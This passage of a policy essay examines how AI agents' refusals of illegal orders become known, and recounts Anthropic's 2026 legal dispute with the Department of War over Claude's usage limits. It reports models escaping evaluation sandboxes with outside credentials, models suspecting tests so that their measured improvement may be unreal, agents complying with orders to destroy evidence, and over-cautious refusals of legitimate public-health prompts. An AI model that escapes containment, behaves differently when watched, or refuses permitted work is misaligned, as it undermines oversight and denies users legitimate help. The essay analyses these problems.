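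Anthropic's later models seem less likely to break out of a sandbox, or closed test environment. The company used a deliberately weakened sandbox to run more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which an agent could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39 per cent of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also expressed suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic concedes makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists the same tendency among that report's critical findings. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests.

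### What never reaches the record

When an agent obeys an illegal order, neither side has a reason to disclose it. If the order was to destroy evidence, for example, the agent's log may show only that it emptied a folder, and the vendor may not know that an inquiry was under way. A vendor that does find out has a commercial reason to stay quiet. Such cases become public mainly through prosecutions, leaks and whistleblowers, probably years later, when the model version is no longer in service.

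Refusals are nearly as hard to see. Most happen in private conversations that a developer can't publish without exposing its customers. A principal whose illegal order was refused is unlikely to disclose it. Developers could publish the total number of refusals, but that would count policy breaches and mistaken refusals along with illegal orders. To build a reputation for lawful refusal, a developer would have to report how many orders it judged illegal, how it made those judgments, and how many of those orders its agents refused.

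Use on classified networks leaves no public trace of either kind. This is a serious gap, because the coercers of most concern in the law-following proposal work in governments, and their most dangerous orders are likely to be secret. Even Anthropic's conduct in its dispute with the Department of War concerns the terms the company would accept, and shows little about what Claude did when given an order.

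The incident record over-represents organisations that look for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins because it went back through old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that never searched would have a cleaner record, even if its agents behaved worse. The 2026 safety report found that companies' economic incentives hinder transparency, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

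Outsiders often can't check the details a company does disclose. In its October report, Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Those are good reasons, but without the names, readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement that the cases were minor. An official could also notice that Anthropic's published assessment of the risk from misaligned models rose from "very low" to "low" between July and September, but could hardly evaluate the change.

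### What independent audits could add

Illinois legislators considered outside audits of AI developers in SB 315. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI developers and committed his company to doing so. How much either measure adds to the record of refusals depends on what the auditors and evaluators may see and publish.

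Outside organisations already test some AI systems before release. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the evaluator Frontier Design both tested Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Such testers see only what the developer gives them. The blogger thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which was stronger at AI research than the released version. A finding about refusals in an early version would need to be treated with the same caution as any record that predates an update.

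Embedded evaluators could fix several of these faults. They could test every new version on the same set of illegal orders, keep the set secret so that nobody trained on it, publish how many refusals had turned into compliance, and record how long each repair took. They could also read what outsiders can't, such as the unredacted text of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and check whether the developer had looked for incidents as hard as it claimed.

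Finding secret compliance in real use would be much harder. Suppose one order in 100,000 to archive agents is illegal. An auditor who read 1,000 orders at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, and would need to read about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance. She would do better to search for deletions made shortly after an inquiry opened, but the agency knows those dates and the developer usually doesn't. She would also need the operator's logs and access to classified systems, and a state law or a company's invitation is unlikely to give her that access.

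One argument against going that far is that logs of this kind contain the private business of people who have done nothing wrong. An auditor with access to them is also another party a government could pressure, and an auditor whom the developer pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. Limiting auditors to flagged orders and having someone other than the developer appoint them would reduce these problems, but the auditors would miss more.

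A confidential audit could deter the official if she expected the auditor to report her order to a prosecutor. It would add nothing to the agent's reputation, because it can't change what she believes about the agent's record. This deterrent would work only for agents whose logs someone audits. An agency that runs an open-weight model on its own servers could keep its logs from the developer's auditors, and heise online notes that such models are particularly easy to get past.

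## A developer's refusal under government pressure: Anthropic and the Department of War, 2026

The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, runs Claude on systems whose logs Anthropic cannot read. In 2026 the two fought, in public and in two courts, over how the Department could use the model. The dispute is probably the best-documented case of a government pressing an AI developer to withdraw a refusal. Much of the evidence is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

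### The demand and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security customers. The usage policy for this work allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

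The Department seems not to have objected at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, in talks about putting Claude on a new platform called GenAI.mil, the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

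Dario Amodei explained the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic did not believe Claude could yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. It also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never had in mind, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

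On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department could choose from many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and every other agency. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

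Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access. The next afternoon, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to make the designation. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

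### From the announcement to the courts

Michael wrote the formal justification afterwards, on 2 March, the next working day. His four-page memorandum described Anthropic as a hostile company that might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received two notices on 4 March, each under a different statute. That morning Michael, who was still negotiating a contract with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

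Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began ending their use of Claude. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and fears. The company estimated that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026.

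Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two statutes have different routes of appeal. On 26 March Judge Lin, in California, blocked the measures before her while the case went on. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war.

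Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Department, two to one. The court's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) shows that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Some accounts confuse the two judges' positions. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reproduces a Bloomberg Law passage that credits Henderson with the majority opinion, though the article later says correctly that she dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the statute's definition of a risk, while other reports say she argued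 the opposite.

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also open manipulation of how a product works, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
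| Outcome | The designation was unlawful | The exclusion stands |

The outcomes are legally compatible because the statutes differ. The second statute covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the majority decided that training a model to decline certain tasks is such manipulation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but held that a supplier's motive is irrelevant under this statute.

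Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, with the request still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

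### A refusal of uses that the Department called lawful

The Department sought permission only for lawful uses, and Anthropic objected to surveillance partly on the grounds that the law had not kept up with the technology. The case therefore tests a reputation for refusing a government and is at most indirect evidence about a reputation for refusing to take part in crimes.

An agent that refused only illegal orders could have worked under the Department's clause without conflict, provided both sides agreed on what the law allowed. If they disagreed, a department that decides for itself which uses are lawful could present the disputed order as authorised, much as the official in the opening case might produce a legal opinion about her emails. But she would have to keep her demand secret, while Hegseth could make his openly and defend it in court.

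The appeals court's reasoning may still affect lawful refusal. If training a model to decline a task is manipulation whatever the motive, then so is training it to refuse to destroy records. But the Department would also have to find that such training endangered national security, and a court might well reject the idea that an agent is dangerous because it won't commit crimes. Even so, a developer that wanted to sell law-following agents to the military would have reason to write the agents' refusal of illegal orders into the contract.

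### Why the limits did not prevent the demand

The two limits had been in the policy for as long as the Department had used Claude. According to the simplest version of the theory, a coercer does not make a demand it expects to be refused, so the Department would not have asked.

The Department may not have expected the refusal to last. Anthropic had published its limits, but nothing in Lin's account suggests that it had ever defended them against a penalty of this size. It had also just given up most of its other restrictions at the Department's request, so a negotiator could reasonably have concluded that the last two were negotiable as well. Giving up most restrictions to keep a few may make a developer look willing to give up the rest, even if the developer sees those concessions as proof of how much the remaining restrictions matter.

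The demand was also easy for the Department to make. After January every AI supplier was to get the same clause, so officials did not have to single out Anthropic or predict its answer. Carrying out the threat caused the Department more trouble, bringing two lawsuits, a defeat in one of them, and the prospect of replacing a model that Hegseth himself admired. Such consequences were supposed to make demands on developers rarer than private pressure on a running agent, but they did not stop him.

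One possible reason is that punishing Anthropic was useful in itself. Lin concluded that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", and presumed the intended audience was other AI companies and defence contractors. A coercer with its own reputation to protect would have reason to make such an example.

The value of making an example of Anthropic depends on how many other developers would otherwise resist. Suppose that the Department loses 10 units of value by losing Claude, gains 8 each time another developer agrees to the clause, and expects five more such negotiations. Punishing Anthropic is then worthwhile if it raises each developer's chance of agreeing by more than 25 percentage points. But if each developer already has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the example can add at most 10 points, worth 4 units in total. Hegseth's remark about vendors who had never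 objected therefore seems inconsistent with a calculated example. Perhaps he was less sure of them than he sounded, or expected to make harder demands later. Or he and the President may simply have been angry, which would fit the tone of their posts.

Lin found that the government retaliated for Anthropic's public criticism, a narrower motive than punishing refusal, and that it would plausibly have made a quiet deal once it had punished the company. The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. The D.C. Circuit likewise attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term.

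This disagreement matters for reputation because, if Lin is right, the publicity that builds a reputation also attracts the penalty. A developer might escape punishment by refusing in private, but the refusal would deter only the officials who received it, since nobody else would know about it. If the appeals court is right, silence would not have protected Anthropic, and a developer that was going to refuse anyway might as well do so publicly.

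The government also weakened its threat during the litigation by arguing that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model regardless of the contract's terms. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared the company. A threat gives its target a reason to yield only if yielding prevents the punishment, so a developer that believed the government's argument would have less reason to yield. Most developers will probably pay more attention to the ultimatum, which offered Anthropic a clear way to avoid punishment.

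### Other vendors and their terms

OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin's order describes the deal only through a memorandum from Amodei to his staff, which a news site published. Amodei mentioned a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Department had supposedly agreed on and dismissed it as "safety theater". The memorandum is poor evidence of the contract's terms because Amodei was writing angrily about a competitor. OpenAI may have kept some limits by technical means if the safety layer restricts what the Department can do, but it kept little if Amodei was right.

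Hegseth's January memorandum is better evidence of what the Department wanted from other AI developers. It required the clause in every contract for AI services, so other developers that signed new contracts presumably accepted it, though officials could have made exceptions or agreed to side conditions.

Displacement was therefore easy, at least for ordinary work. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude from being licensed for two uses, but it could not stop the Department from seeking the same services elsewhere. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, which suggests some resistance inside rival companies. Such employees could make displacement harder by objecting to the same demand at their own company, but the brief does not show that they would.

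The government apparently had no adequate substitute for one Anthropic product. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and briefed officials on it. The White House discussed ways to collaborate, and, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were beginning to use the model. Lin took this as evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur. It also suggests that a developer can withstand pressure better when the coercer needs something that nobody else sells. That advantage does not come from a record of refusals, and it may not last beyond a competitor's next release.

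### Whose refusals counted

The government's briefs repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to make the model suitable for the agency's work, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with how the company resolved the problem.

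The CDC refusals are weak evidence about Claude Gov. The commercial model has safeguards that can intervene when they detect activity Anthropic considers harmful. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. If the commercial safeguards caused the CDC refusals, Claude Gov would not have repeated them. If the training caused them, some of the same caution might have carried over to Claude Gov, but the Department could have checked by giving it similar prompts.

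The appeals court also considered past refusals, citing restrictions in Claude that had stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. PJ Media reports that these requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, and that Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of this work. Some of the refusals therefore probably came from models the Department no longer relied on.

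Katsas connected the old refusals to the new models through the developer. He wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Department could reasonably worry about the systems it would use later. Of the three possible carriers of a reputation, he chose the developer, which seems right for predicting what Anthropic might do next.

His inference from the refusals themselves is more doubtful. An over-cautious reply to a public health official is a sign of imprecise training and does not show that the company would deliberately build its contract terms into a military model. But mistaken and deliberate refusals look alike in a list, and together they gave the Department a lawful reason to distrust Anthropic. A developer that wants to be known for refusing crimes has a strong reason to avoid refusing legitimate work, because a government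 can use those refusals against it.

The parties also disputed how much control Anthropic had over deployed models. Judge Lin found that the usage policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor see how the Department used Claude. Once installed, a model doesn't change, and Anthropic cannot access it or switch it off. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before the Department approves it. Michael declared in mid-March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but in his second declaration a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions.

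The two courts' descriptions conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic has no power over a version in use but a great deal over the next one. Lin thought the Department's own tests dealt with the risk from new versions, since the government had offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The appeals court was less willing to second-guess the Department. Tests can miss a rare flaw in any developer's models, as the earlier calculation about 300 random trials shows, and the government conceded before Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

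Anthropic couldn't observe the military's use of Claude, so the two limits depended on the Department choosing to honour its contract. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would not have known whether the model refused or complied.

### The Department's worry and the companies'

The Department had serious reasons to dislike the arrangement. A commander who relies on a model needs to know it will work, and a refusal at the wrong moment could cost lives. Katsas described the fear that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May he said the government could still be left with an unpredictable model, and that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined his opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box".

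Two incidents increased the worry. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call them for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits during an operation. An officer facing an incoming attack would have no time for that call. Lin read the remark as an offer of flexibility, since the limits would otherwise have had no exceptions. Then an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it. The appeals court still counted the disagreement among the Department's reasons for uncertainty.

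There is also the democratic objection that nobody elected Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier taking on essential military work while keeping control over which lawful tasks its product will perform.

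This argument supports the Department's right to buy from someone else, which nobody contested. Lin repeatedly noted that the Department could have ended the contract by ordinary means, with Anthropic's help. The argument gives much weaker support to the wider measures, because banning Claude across civilian agencies or banning a contractor's unrelated dealings with Anthropic does not make a missile defence system more reliable. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion from the Department's supply chain, which is easier to defend on grounds of reliability.

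A company that refuses a contract term now risks a larger penalty than losing the contract. Henderson wrote that a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". Anthropic argues in its petition that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade associations that wrote to Lin's court said their members feared similar treatment without any prior findings or process. They have an interest in the outcome, but the fear is plausible. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the Department can impose this kind of exclusion at less legal risk than it faced in March, so the threat will be more credible next time.

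### What others can infer from one dispute

By the time of the rehearing petition in October, Anthropic had kept both limits for almost eight months after the ultimatum. That should make observers somewhat more confident that it will refuse again, but how much more depends on how likely they think an uncommitted developer was to hold out too. Suppose an official initially saw a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic was committed to the limits. If she thinks an uncommitted developer had a one-in-five chance of holding out, her estimate should rise to 83 per cent. If she thinks the chance was two in three, because the developer's staff and customers admired the stand, her estimate should rise only to 60 per cent.

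The email of 4 March adds to the doubt, because Michael thought a deal was close and Lin's order does not describe the terms of the latest draft. Anthropic may have been about to get its limits accepted, or to agree to wording that weakened them. The officials in the talks know which, and they may have learned something about the company that the public has not.

A single dispute cannot show how often a reputation for refusal deters governments. Demands that officials considered and dropped leave no public record, so a study of open disputes would include only cases where deterrence failed. A single case also cannot separate the effect of the refusal from the effects of the rest of the relationship between the two sides. In his memorandum, Amodei blamed Anthropic's treatment partly on its failure to support the President and its support for AI regulation. A developer with better political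 connections might have refused the same clause and lost only the contract.

The most useful evidence would come from the Department's next demands. If it asked Anthropic for the same concession again without threats, or stopped asking, the company's record might be part of the reason, although a favourable court ruling or a better competitor could have the same effect. Other developers' behaviour will be harder to interpret. If none of them asks the Department for such limits, Anthropic's treatment may have frightened them, or they may never have wanted the limits, as Hegseth said in February.
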